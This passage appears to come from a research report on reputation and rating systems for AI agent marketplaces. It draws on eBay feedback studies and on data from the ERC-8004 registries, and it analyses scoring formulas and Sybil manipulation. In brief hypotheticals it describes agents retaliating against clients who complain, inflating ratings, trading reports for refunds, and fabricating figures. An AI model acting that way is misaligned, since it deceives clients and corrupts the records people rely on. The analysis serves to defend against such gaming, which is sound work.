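Binding has drawbacks for honest operators. It excludes people without acceptable documents, exposes developers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and shows competitors how many agents a firm runs and what they do. A cryptographic scheme such as Friedman and Resnick's can hide the operator's name, but a shared record still reveals which agents have the same operator. Dishonest operators can pay someone else to register for them. In some cases, there may be nobody to register. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that law has always reached companies and other nonhuman legal persons through human officeholders, and that an AI agent may have no identifiable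 human behind it.

How much of this is practical depends on where the agents interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, distinguishes deployments inside one organisation, deployments under rules shared by several organisations, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace with shared rules can require verification for entry, but an open registry can't easily do so and stay open. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps.

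Shared records also create a problem that Tirole (1996) analysed for firms and other groups in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. When outsiders see an individual's record imperfectly, they also judge that individual by the group's past, which affects the individual's incentive to behave well. A group's bad history can therefore outlast the people who caused it. Agents from different operators that share a platform or a model face this problem, because each operator controls only its own conduct. In a fleet with one operator, by contrast, the operator can fix or remove the bad agent.

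Pooling also helps small or short-lived agents. *The Economics of Collective Brands* argues that a small firm may be unable to establish a reputation for quality on its own, and so has little reason to invest in quality, while a shared brand gives customers more information. An agent that exists for an hour will never build much of a record of its own, so its operator's record is the main one available.

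### Twenty agents, one of them faulty

Suppose an operator runs 20 extraction agents with 100 reports each. Nineteen have 98 favourable reports each. The other drops the minus sign from negative numbers and has only 60. A registry could score each agent separately, give all of them the operator's average, or mix the two. In this mix, an agent's own record gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 25), where *n* is its number of reports, and the operator's average gets the rest. With 100 reports, the agent's own record counts for 80% of its score and the operator's average for 20%.

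| Scoring rule | Each good agent | Faulty agent | Replacement with no reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Per agent | 98.0% | 60.0% | Newcomer score |
| Per operator | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Mix | 97.6% | 67.2% | 96.1% |

Averaging by operator lowers each good agent's score by only 1.9 points. It harms the client who hires the faulty agent far more, because a service that fails 40% of the time appears to fail 4% of the time. The mix warns this client much better and lowers each good agent's score by 0.4 points.

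All three rules deduct the same total from the operator, 38 points across the fleet, but they differ in how much of this penalty the operator can escape by deleting the faulty agent and starting a replacement. With separate scores, the only remaining penalty is the replacement's newcomer score. With the operator's average, all 38 points of the penalty remain, provided the registry keeps counting the deleted agent's reports. With the mix, about 9 remain, which seems reasonable for a programming error, since the operator ought to delete a faulty agent.

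It is too lenient if the agent was inventing figures on purpose. The registry might then suspend the operator, but suspending the whole fleet over one bad agent is unfair to large operators. If each agent has a 1% chance per month of a false finding of fraud, and these errors are independent, an operator with one agent has an 11% chance of suspension within a year, compared with 91% for an operator with 20 agents. A fairer rule would consider the number of proven frauds per job across the whole fleet. The registry would still need evidence of what went wrong, because a client may leave the same bad rating for an invented table as for a misread one.

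## Collecting feedback: what eBay and later marketplaces showed

A registry can be used to distinguish an invented table from a misread one only if clients report what happened, and people often don't. Over thirty years, eBay has repeatedly changed how it collects ratings, and economists have measured the effects of several of these changes. The raters in these studies were all people, so everything below about agents as raters is inference.

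### From open comments to completed sales

When eBay introduced feedback in February 1996, any user could rate any other, even if the two had never traded. According to *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016), this rule ended in February 2000. Since then, only the buyer and seller in a sale have been able to rate each other for it. ERC-8004 moved in the opposite direction, from feedback tied to an accepted task to feedback from anyone with an address.

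After each eBay sale, the buyer and seller could each leave a positive, neutral or negative rating and a short comment, which eBay published immediately. The main score was the number of users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. A seller with 500 positives and 100 negatives therefore had the same score as one with 400 positives and no negatives. eBay added the percentage of positive ratings in 2003. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) lists further fixes. From 2004, two traders could agree to withdraw their ratings of each other. From 2005, eBay ignored ratings from users who left the site soon afterwards. It also made members go through a tutorial before leaving a neutral or negative rating, so those ratings took more work to leave than positive ones.

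### What buyers paid for a good record

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tested how much a good record was worth by having one dealer sell similar goods under different names. The dealer, co-author John Swanson, sold vintage postcards and had a net score above 2,000. Over twelve weeks he offered matched lots under his usual name and seven new ones, assigning the lots to names at random. He gave every buyer the same service.

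In the 198 usable pairs, Swanson sold 63% of the lots listed under his established name and 56% of those listed under the new names. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used the established name. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 18%. Some of the premium may also have come from past customers who trusted Swanson from experience. People who had rated him before the study accounted for 24% of the bidding under his established name, but only 11% under the new ones.

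If the extraction service could charge the same premium, its record would earn it an extra quarter of a cent per document. It would have to process about 74,000 documents to earn the $180 it could take in ten minutes of fraud. At 1,000 documents a day, that would take ten or eleven weeks, though the extra sales from a good record would shorten the time. Whether agents would pay a premium depends on how their operators set them up. For example, if an agent buys from the cheapest service with a score above 95%, it gives services no reason to aim for 99%.

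In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought from three of the new names and left one or two complaints about each. Names with complaints then sold 14 of 35 lots, compared with 16 of 35 for similar names without any, and prices did not differ measurably. A test this small could easily miss a modest effect. But early complaints did help predict later ones. In eBay sales from one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no earlier neutral or negative ones got a neutral or negative rating 0.71% of the time. For sellers with exactly one earlier neutral or negative rating, the figure was 2.5%.

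Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score and never clicked through to the complaints. Agents shouldn't have this problem if they ask the registry for the full reports instead of only an average, because software can read all 350 reports about the older service almost as easily as a single number.

### After the first complaint

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found a much stronger reaction to complaints. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before its first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. Ten weeks of that decline would leave the seller with about a quarter of the sales it would have had if the earlier growth had continued. This was not an experiment, so worse service may have caused both the complaint and some of the lost sales.

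Cabral and Hortacsu found that after a seller's first negative rating, later ones arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. Sellers may try less hard once they have lost a spotless record, because the next complaint hurts them less. Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave, and sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have cheated buyers once they had decided to leave, while others may have left because business was already going badly.

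Client agents could make the first complaint even more damaging. If many of them refuse any service with a score below 98%, a service could lose all of those clients within a minute when one report pushes it below that threshold, even if the report is mistaken. The decline in quality before sellers leave doesn't depend on who writes the ratings, so operators may also let an agent's quality drop before they retire it.

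### Retaliation

Until 2008, eBay buyers who complained risked a bad rating in return. Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 sales in seven countries from 2006 and 2007. Buyers and sellers each left feedback about 70% of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left it in 49% of sales, but both did so in 64%. Much of this was polite reciprocation, with sellers rating 87% of the buyers who had already rated them and only 51% of those who hadn't.

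When the buyer and seller both left critical feedback, the seller left theirs second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers typically answered a negative rating with one of their own within a day, but took about three days to give a negative rating to a buyer who had praised them.

Both sides left critical ratings in less than 1.2% of the sales in which both left feedback. But retaliation was rare partly because buyers avoided provoking it, by waiting for the seller to go first or by not reporting bad experiences. Bolton and colleagues cite Dellarocas and Wood's estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay sales. But in one of Bolton and colleagues' own samples, only 1.4% of American buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. Buyers cared about their own ratings because about 65% of traders both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from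 both roles.

An agent could retaliate to deter complaints, even if it might not do so out of anger. Retaliation would do little harm to the bank's agent, which sells nothing, but it could lower the score of an agent that buys extractions and sells credit reports. ERC-8004 makes retaliation easier than eBay did, because a service can rate the complainer's agent from a new wallet that has never traded with it. An operator who expects retaliation may instruct their agent to report only good experiences.

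### Blind and one-sided ratings

Bolton and colleagues tested two remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students, who traded for real money. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller then decided what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100%. Every student played both roles over the rounds, and giving a rating cost a small amount. Payment was automatic, so sellers never had a legitimate complaint about a buyer.

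Some groups used open ratings, as on eBay, where either side could wait to see the other's rating and respond to it. Other groups used blind ratings, where neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own. In the remaining groups, traders left open ratings, but buyers could also rate the quality on a separate five-point scale, which sellers couldn't see before rating the buyer.

| Result | Open | Blind | Open plus buyers' extra rating |
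|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two sides' ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a net score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in market efficiency over open ratings | – | 16% | 27% |

With either remedy, buyers rated mediocre goods (those with quality between 40% and 99%) more strictly, so sellers' scores predicted quality better. Only the extra rating produced statistically significant gains in quality, prices and efficiency. Blind ratings reduced the number of reports, because traders could no longer encourage a positive rating by giving one first.

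Some evidence from outside the laboratory points to the same effect. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for jobs, switched to blind ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings then fell from 0.62 to 0.21, though average ratings didn't change significantly. Programmers also received fewer ratings than before.

eBay chose the extra rating. From spring 2007, buyers could give a seller one to five stars for the item description, communication, shipping time and shipping charges. eBay published only averages, and only once a seller had at least ten ratings, so sellers couldn't tell who had given them a bad one. About 15% of buyers who gave an average of one star still left a positive public rating. Sellers gave only 0.4% of these buyers a negative rating, compared with 47% of those who gave one star and also complained publicly.

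Both remedies would need changes to suit agents. Blind ratings are easy to implement, since each side can publish a hash of its rating and reveal the rating later. But a seller can keep a complaint hidden until the deadline by not rating the buyer. RentACoder's deadline was two weeks, in which an agent that answers ten requests a second could answer about 12 million, so a blind period for agents should probably last minutes. Publishing only averages would hide who complained, except on a public blockchain, where anyone can see which address sent each report. It would also stop outsiders from checking whether the raters were real customers.

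### The ban on negative ratings of buyers

In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving neutral or negative ratings for buyers. When it announced the change, eBay said that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers. Two studies found that the market improved, but they disagree about why.

Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 sellers on eBay's American site from July 2006 to July 2009, a period that included eBay's 2008 ban on sellers leaving negative feedback for buyers. They used star ratings to measure the sellers' performance because the ban did not change the rules for those ratings. After the ban, buyers became significantly more satisfied, and sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate. Klein and colleagues conclude that the ban worked mainly by getting existing sellers to behave better.

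Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement in quality to weak sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to better behaviour. Their result may differ from that of Klein and colleagues partly because the two studies measured different things. If a bad seller stays on eBay but loses half its customers, buyers as a group get better service, which Hui and colleagues count in their figure. Klein and colleagues followed individual sellers, so their measure of exit would miss it. Their sample also had a higher proportion of large sellers than eBay as a whole.

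eBay's ban on negative feedback from sellers helped because buyers had been afraid that sellers would retaliate if they complained. A similar rule would achieve little for client agents unless they or their operators fear retaliation. If they do, the market could respond faster than eBay's did, since a client can switch services between requests and an operator can switch to a better model the same day. A ban also prevents sellers from warning one another about dishonest buyers. This matters less where buyers pay first, as with x402's basic payment, although sellers would still need protection from false complaints.

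### What silence means

Buyers did not become fully candid once retaliation ended. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) describes people as less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Politeness can also distort the ratings people do leave. Fradkin and colleagues found in 2017 that 20% of Airbnb guests who privately said they wouldn't recommend a host still gave that host a favourable public rating.

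The share of positive ratings is therefore a poor guide to quality. In data that Nosko and Tadelis published in 2015, the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings, and only a tenth of sellers had less than 98.21%. The bank's older service, at 97.1%, would have been in the bottom tenth.

Nosko and Tadelis proposed a measure called "effective percent positive", which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including unrated ones. Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* gives an example with two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative. Both have 99% by the usual measure, but if one made 120 sales and the other 150, their effective scores are about 83% and 66%. Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure by changing eBay's search ranking so that some shoppers saw sellers with high effective scores nearer the top. Those shoppers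 were more likely to buy on eBay again.

People skip ratings to save effort or avoid unpleasantness, but an agent may skip them because its operator never switched them on, or because filing a report on a blockchain costs too much for a 3-cent purchase. A missing report is more informative when the agent rates nearly every other seller it buys from.

A registry could calculate an effective score for agents by counting payments on the blockchain, but competitors could manipulate it. Suppose the older service has 340 favourable reports from 400 sales, which gives it an effective score of 85%. A competitor could lower the score to 68% by buying 100 documents for $3 and leaving no reports. The registry could reduce the damage by counting only clients that regularly leave reports, or by counting each client once.

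eBay has recently started to treat silence as a good sign. According to eBay's *Updates to Feedback*, British sellers have received automatic positive ratings since the end of April 2025. An order qualifies if tracking shows it arrived on time and the buyer has neither left feedback nor reported a problem seven days later. The rating counts towards the seller's score but carries a label, and the buyer can replace it. Morton (2025), in *New eBay Seller Protections Coming Soon*, reports that eBay planned to extend this to all American sellers in September, and that only about one in three buyers was leaving feedback.

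This change can reverse the ranking in Chicago Booth's example. If every order without feedback qualifies for an automatic rating, the seller with 120 sales gets 119 positive ratings, or 99.2%. The seller with 150 sales, which ranks lower on Nosko and Tadelis's measure, gets 149, or 99.3%.

An agent market could easily copy automatic ratings, because software can check whether a service replied on time and in the right format. But a table delivered on time may still contain wrong figures, so the bank's agent should be able to revise a report later, and a registry should show an automatic "delivered on time" separately from a client's opinion of the work.

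eBay also used to remove some complaints automatically if the seller had accepted a free return and refunded the buyer. It ended this in Britain in April 2025, and Value Added Resource's *eBay US August 2025 Seller Update* (2025) gives September 3 as the American date. As eBay explained, a free return doesn't mean that the buyer had a good experience. The same applies to an extraction service that refunds 3 cents for a wrong table. The refund is a point in its favour, but the next client still needs to know about the mistake.

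### Ratings that rise over time

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden found that public ratings in an online labour market rose over the years without a matching improvement in clients' private feedback. They attribute this to raters' reluctance to harm the people they rate. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating does real damage, so satisfied and mildly dissatisfied clients both give five. This raises the average further and makes the next four-star rating even more harmful.

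Agents that report measurements should be less prone to rating inflation, because a measurement such as response time leaves little room for generosity. But ERC-8004 also accepts general scores for "quality", and a language model trained to be agreeable may be generous with them. If it looks at a service's existing ratings before choosing its own, it could push the average up just as people do. eBay attached a description to each star, so that four stars for shipping time meant the seller had shipped "quickly". A similar definition for agents, such as "no wrong figures in a sample of 20", would reduce this drift, provided clients check the sample.

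### Bought praise

Sellers can also pay for good ratings. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied this practice on Amazon in *The Market for Fake Reviews*. Sellers recruited customers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases after they left five-star reviews. Ratings and sales rose during recruiting, but the gains disappeared within about a month after it stopped. One-star reviews then became more common, which suggests many of the products were poor.

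The customers had really bought the products, so requiring proof of payment would not have exposed them. Agents could trade favourable reports for refunds without a Facebook group, and software could send each refund seconds after the report appeared. A registry could look for payments from the service back to its raters, but the operator can send the refund from a different wallet.

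## Combining reports into a score, and how cheaply fake reports move it

Fake praise is cheaper in an open agent registry than on Amazon, because an operator can write the review itself from a spare wallet and pay only a transaction fee. How much that review raises the agent's score depends on how clients combine reports.

### The plain average

ERC-8004 provides a function that averages an agent's reports, filtered by the raters and tags the client selects, and excludes withdrawn reports. It does not store the resulting score. The client has to supply a list of raters because of a warning in the standard, noted by Xiong and colleagues, that averaging over everyone invites Sybil attacks. But the bank's agent knows none of the raters, so it has no good way to choose which ones to list.

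Suppose an agent has *n* reports with a mean of *m*, and someone wants to move the mean to *t* with one more report. The existing reports add up to *nm*. After the new one, the total has to be (*n* + 1)*t*, so the new report must be

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

If ten reports average 80, one more report of 11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190 raises the average to 90. ERC-8004 allows this because its contract accepts any value up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. A long honest history doesn't protect an agent, because an attacker can submit a more extreme value. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9, and one report of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

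A registry can cap reports at 100. An attacker then needs at least

*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

top ratings, which in the example is ten. Each honest report now makes the attack a little more expensive, but ten false reports may still cost only a few cents.

When values are capped, a high average is easier to lower than to raise. Suppose clients only use services with at least 95% favourable reports. The older extraction service has 340 favourable reports out of 350, so eight false complaints bring it to just under 95%. It then needs 272 new favourable reports to return to 97.1%, because offsetting one complaint at that level takes 34 of them.

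### Medians and trimmed means

The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest share of the data that someone must control to push the result as far as they like. A single report can do this to the mean if its value has no limit, so the mean's breakdown point approaches zero as reports accumulate. The median is the middle report when all are sorted by value, and its breakdown point is about half. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. If it discards 20% at each end, its breakdown point is about 20%.

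Take ten honest reports of 60, 70, 75, 80, 80, 80, 85, 85, 90 and 95, which average 80, and add some fake ones.

| Fake reports added | Mean | Trimmed mean (20% off each end) | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 80.0 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| One of 190 | 90.0 | 82.1 | 80.0 |
| Seven of 100 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| Ten of 100 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 97.5 |

The absurd report of 190 barely affects the trimmed mean and doesn't affect the median at all. But if the attacker files perfect ratings of 100, seven are enough to raise both to 90, while the mean takes ten. A high breakdown point protects against unlimited distortion, but an attacker may need only enough distortion to get past a client's threshold.

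These methods also discard evidence that clients need. Suppose an agent serves 85 clients perfectly, cheats 15, and receives 85 reports of 100 and 15 of zero. Its median and trimmed mean are both 100. The median is nearly useless for yes-or-no reports, since an extraction agent with 60 favourable reports out of 100 has the same median as one with 98. Trimming makes more sense for measurements such as response time, where an extreme value is probably a mistake, than for reports of fraud, where it may be the only honest warning.

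A registry should limit how much one rater can contribute to a score, whatever formula it uses. Xiong and colleagues found a rater on Base who had filed 1,181 reports about a single agent. Averaging each rater's reports first would give each rater one vote, but the same person could get around this by filing from 1,181 wallets.

### Counting the evidence

The plain average ranks the newer extraction service, with 12 perfect reports, above the older one, with 350 reports, because it ignores how little evidence supports the 100%. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a score that takes the amount of evidence into account.

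Their method treats an agent as having an unknown success rate. Before any reports arrive, every rate from 0 to 100% counts as equally likely. This starting assumption is called the prior. After *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, the likely rates follow a curve known as a beta distribution, and the score is its expected value:

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. An agent with seven good reports and one bad one gets 0.8 instead of the plain average of 0.875, and an agent with no reports gets 0.5. A half-satisfied client can split a report equally between good and bad, and a registry can give more weight to reports on expensive jobs, as ENISA also suggests. With this score, the older extraction service gets 96.9% and the newer one gets 92.9%.

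Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, add shrinkage, which pulls a score toward a neutral value when there is little evidence behind it. They built Cairn, a service where agents look up tools, data sources and other agents before using them and rate them afterwards. Each report has a score from 0 to 1 and a weight, which is 1 if the rater used the thing directly and 0.5 if it only inspected it. Cairn also reduces the weight of old reports, which the examples here ignore. It first calculates the Beta score, *μ*. Then it calculates a confidence *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the total weight of the reports, and publishes

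*cμ* + (1 − *c*) × 0.5.

If an unrated agent receives one fully negative report, *μ* is 1/3 and *c* is 1/4. The published score is 0.25 × 0.333 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.458, whereas a plain average would be zero.

| Record | Plain average | Beta score | With Cairn's shrinkage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No reports | – | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| One complaint | 0.0% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| 12 favourable | 100.0% | 92.9% | 84.3% |
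| 340 favourable out of 350 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

A score near 50% can mean that an agent is mediocre or that nobody knows anything about it. Cairn therefore publishes a confidence value with each score, which is zero for an unrated agent. When a client asks for recommendations, Cairn leaves out agents with a confidence below 0.3, so an agent needs two full-weight reports to appear.

Shrinkage makes honest newcomers take longer to prove themselves. An agent with only favourable reports reaches 90% after 8 reports under the Beta score, but needs 22 under Cairn's formula. An honest agent has to find 22 satisfied clients willing to report, while an operator who writes the reports itself pays 22 transaction fees, about 6 cents in total at the prices Xiong and colleagues found on Base.

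Both formulas treat reports as independent, so shrinkage doesn't help if one person wrote them all. Jøsang and Ismail state this assumption, and they also assume that nobody can change identity. They knew of the danger and mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of the men had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first.

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's formula, with slightly stronger shrinkage, in simulations. When raters told the truth about unreliable agents, the scores differed from the agents' real success rates by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The formula also worked when a minority of raters gave everyone zero. Once those raters were about as numerous as the honest ones, it scored nearly all the honest agents as bad.

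### The ERC-8004 registries in their first months

Honest raters may already be a minority in the ERC-8004 registries. Xiong and colleagues collected data on 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 reports on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, from the registries' deployment to May 13, 2026. The data also includes x402 payments and the files that agents and raters linked to.

They argue that an average of reports is usable only if it meets four conditions. The reports must measure the same thing on the same scale, and each must reflect a real dealing. A minority of raters must not be able to move the average wherever they like, and manipulating the score must cost more than it could bring in. The registries met none of these conditions.

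| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reports with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of filing a report | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
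| Raters flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reports from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reports left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Many of the ratings are for agents that nobody could have hired. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no registration file, so a client could not have looked up what they did or how to reach them.

#### Mixed scales

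Because ERC-8004's tags are free text and developers choose their own units, an average across tags can be meaningless. On Base, 764 reports had values above 100, and 730 of these were amounts of revenue. Another 2,946 reports tagged "trade" all had a value of 0, and 957 tagged "miner-vouch" all had a value of 1. These were probably yes-or-no answers, but a plain average counts each as a very low rating.

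Averaging only reports with the same tag doesn't fully solve this. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some raters scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a top mark of 5 and a good mark of 86 average 45.5.

If the scores measured quality, an agent registered on two networks should score similarly on both. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with reports on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.05.

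#### Reports without a dealing behind them

Hardly any raters supplied the optional proof of payment or a record of the task, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether the raters on Base had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the reports. Even these raters may not have paid the agent they rated. The other 95% of reports aren't necessarily fake, because honest clients may have used a free service or paid from a different wallet.

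By Xiong and colleagues' measure, the few reports with proof of payment were no more trustworthy than reports with no evidence. On Base, 92.6% of the reports in each group came from flagged raters.

#### What it costs to move a score

Xiong and colleagues calculated how many perfect ratings an agent would need to average 90, counting only tags that use a scale of 0 to 100. On each network, the median agent needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. One report costs about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum.

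Xiong and colleagues compared this cost with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with traceable payments, the median total was 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a report. The true amounts are higher, because this leaves out payments made to shared wallets or through escrow. Still, few people would defraud an agent's customers for sums this small, so some of the fake reports must have had another purpose.

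*AgentValve* (2026) points out that a score doesn't limit how much money a buyer puts at risk. If the bank's agent accepts any service that scores above 90, spending a quarter of a cent may be enough to get a service accepted for a $3,000 contract as well as for a 3-cent extraction.

#### Raters with the same source of money

A new wallet can't file a report until someone sends it the currency that pays transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each rater's wallet, followed that chain back as far as it went, and put raters with a common source into one group. If the same address had funded raters on two networks, the researchers merged those raters' groups.

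This method can accuse innocent people. Thousands of people who have never met may get their first money from the same exchange, or from a platform that sets up wallets for its users. Xiong and colleagues call the groups only candidates for coordination. To reduce such errors, they ignored money that came from smart contracts, but this lets an operator avoid the test by funding accounts through a smart contract. A careful operator could also avoid it by withdrawing money from several exchanges.

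The wallets' later activity is often better evidence. On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced one contract's transactions to an operator that had funded 80 wallets through it. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common source wrote 90 reports about three agents, and 89% of those reports were perfect scores.

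Some of the groups may not have been promoting anyone. Twenty wallets on BNB Smart Chain wrote 21,863 reports about 312 agents, about three-quarters of the reports on that network, and 73% of those 21,863 reports gave a score of 70. That looks more like an automated grader than promotion, but a grader's opinion should still count only once, even if it comes from twenty wallets.

#### What was left

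On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged raters left most rated agents with no reports. Among agents that kept some reports, the flagged ones had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base.

The signs of targeting were clearest in Ethereum's small market. Flagged raters had reported on 26% of all rated agents there, but on 81% of those with a valid file and a service to sell, which are the agents a client is most likely to consider. Removing the flagged raters' reports lowered these agents' median score by 15.9 points.

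The registries have grown enormously since May. Lehmann (2026) reports in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* that 1,172,447 agents and other services had registered on Ethereum and related networks by late November, but only 87,754 (7.5%) had a valid file that could be opened. Lehmann's list of networks does not include BNB Smart Chain. ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* gives 2,361,344 registrations across all compatible networks in early December. It also reports that ten addresses wrote 34% of all ratings and that 92% of rated agents had exactly one rater. ASPERN sells data about agents, so its figures need independent confirmation, but they suggest that growth has not brought many independent raters.

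### Six proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations for the next version of the standard:

1. Use one standard test to distinguish working agents from reserved names, and give inactive ones no reputation.
2. Fix the unit, range and direction of each tag, and create one tag for overall ratings.
3. Use a median or trimmed mean, enforce each tag's range, limit each rater's influence, and give more weight to scores with many separate raters who have evidence.
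4. Require each report to refer to a payment or a confirmed task, or at least show how many reports do.
5. Make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises, for instance by weighting reports by payments or by having raters lock up money that they lose if someone successfully disputes the report.
6. Provide a default filter that groups raters by source of money or verified identity, caps each group's influence, and prevents an owner's whole group from rating the owner's agent.

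They haven't built or tested any of these. The first two look easy to justify, since they would make reports comparable without requiring anyone to judge which raters are honest. The third would help less than it might seem, because rated agents on Ethereum had an average of two reports each, and the median of two reports equals their mean.

Requiring a payment for each report would stop the cheapest attacks. But Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that x402 payments are almost free to fake. The facilitator pays the transaction fees, and nothing on the blockchain shows whether the same person controls the paying and receiving wallets. In the x402 payments they studied on Base, they could show only $187,861 reaching a service they could name. At most $20.3 million, or 46% of the total value, was not provably manufactured.

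Suppose the operator of the newer extraction service wants it to overtake the older one on the Beta score. The service needs 19 more favourable reports, so the operator buys 19 documents from itself for 57 cents. It gets the 57 cents back and pays about 5 cents to file the reports on Base. *Anduin* (2026) proposes dropping ratings and ranking services by the payments they have received. Clients could then no longer lie in their reports, but the ranking would still have to separate real customers from an operator's own wallets.

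A strict payment rule could also reject honest reports. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the registry accept only payments made directly to an agent's registered wallet, which would reject reports from clients who had sensibly used escrow. Of the 669 reports they found on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 involved deposits into one escrow account shared by many agents, and such a deposit doesn't show which agent it was for.

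The sixth recommendation relies on the same tracing of funds that can mistake an exchange's customers for one person. If each group's influence is capped, a thousand genuine clients who got their money from the same exchange might together count as one rater. The cap is still better than deleting their reports, and a registry could exempt clients who verify their identity.

### One score or several

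Even honest, comparable reports can mislead if a registry combines reports on different kinds of work into one score. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of two agents that might check a financial program for security flaws before it handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging jobs with a success rate of 92%. The second has done 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%. An overall score favours the first agent by 92% to 87%, although its debugging record is weak evidence that it can do security audits.

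Chishti and colleagues propose giving each agent a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, which also records how strictly the results were checked. In their example, one agent has done ten audits that only an automated scanner checked, while another has done 30 that human experts reviewed. Their system would choose the second agent, or ask the first to put up more money as security. They report no experiments, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure how much stronger one kind of check is than another.

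Scoring each kind of work separately leaves less evidence for each score. An agent with 12 favourable reports scores 84.3% under Cairn's formula. If those reports are split evenly across six kinds of work, two for each, it scores 60% in each. A registry can reduce this effect by pulling each task's score toward the agent's overall score instead of toward 50%, much as it can pull an agent's score toward its operator's average.

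A score based on few reports is also easier to overwhelm with fake ones. Suppose only 20 of the older extraction service's 350 reports concern scanned tables. An attacker would need 351 false complaints to outnumber the honest reports behind its overall score, but only 21 to outnumber those behind its score for scanned tables.

Only the quality record should be split this way. An agent that invents figures for one client could do the same in any job, so fraud should probably count against it in all of them. In Chishti and colleagues' example, misconduct during a security audit goes on the agent's security card, but they don't say whether it affects the debugging card. A client hiring that agent to debug its payment software would want to know about the misconduct.

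Separate scores can also cover different qualities of the same work. Cairn accepts ratings for accuracy, response time, cost, reliability, safety, and how much text an agent makes its client's model process. A person comparing sellers on eBay might find so many scores tiresome, but the bank's agent can combine them however it likes. For example, it may accept a slow service if the figures are accurate.

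## Weighting raters: EigenTrust, Sybil identities and limits on trust flow

However the bank's agent combines these scores, it still has to decide whose reports to believe. It could give more weight to raters who have good scores themselves. Each rater's score then depends on other raters' scores, and *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) shows how to calculate them. The algorithm was meant to keep fake files off file-sharing networks, where each participant, or peer, downloads files from the others.

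### How EigenTrust passes trust around

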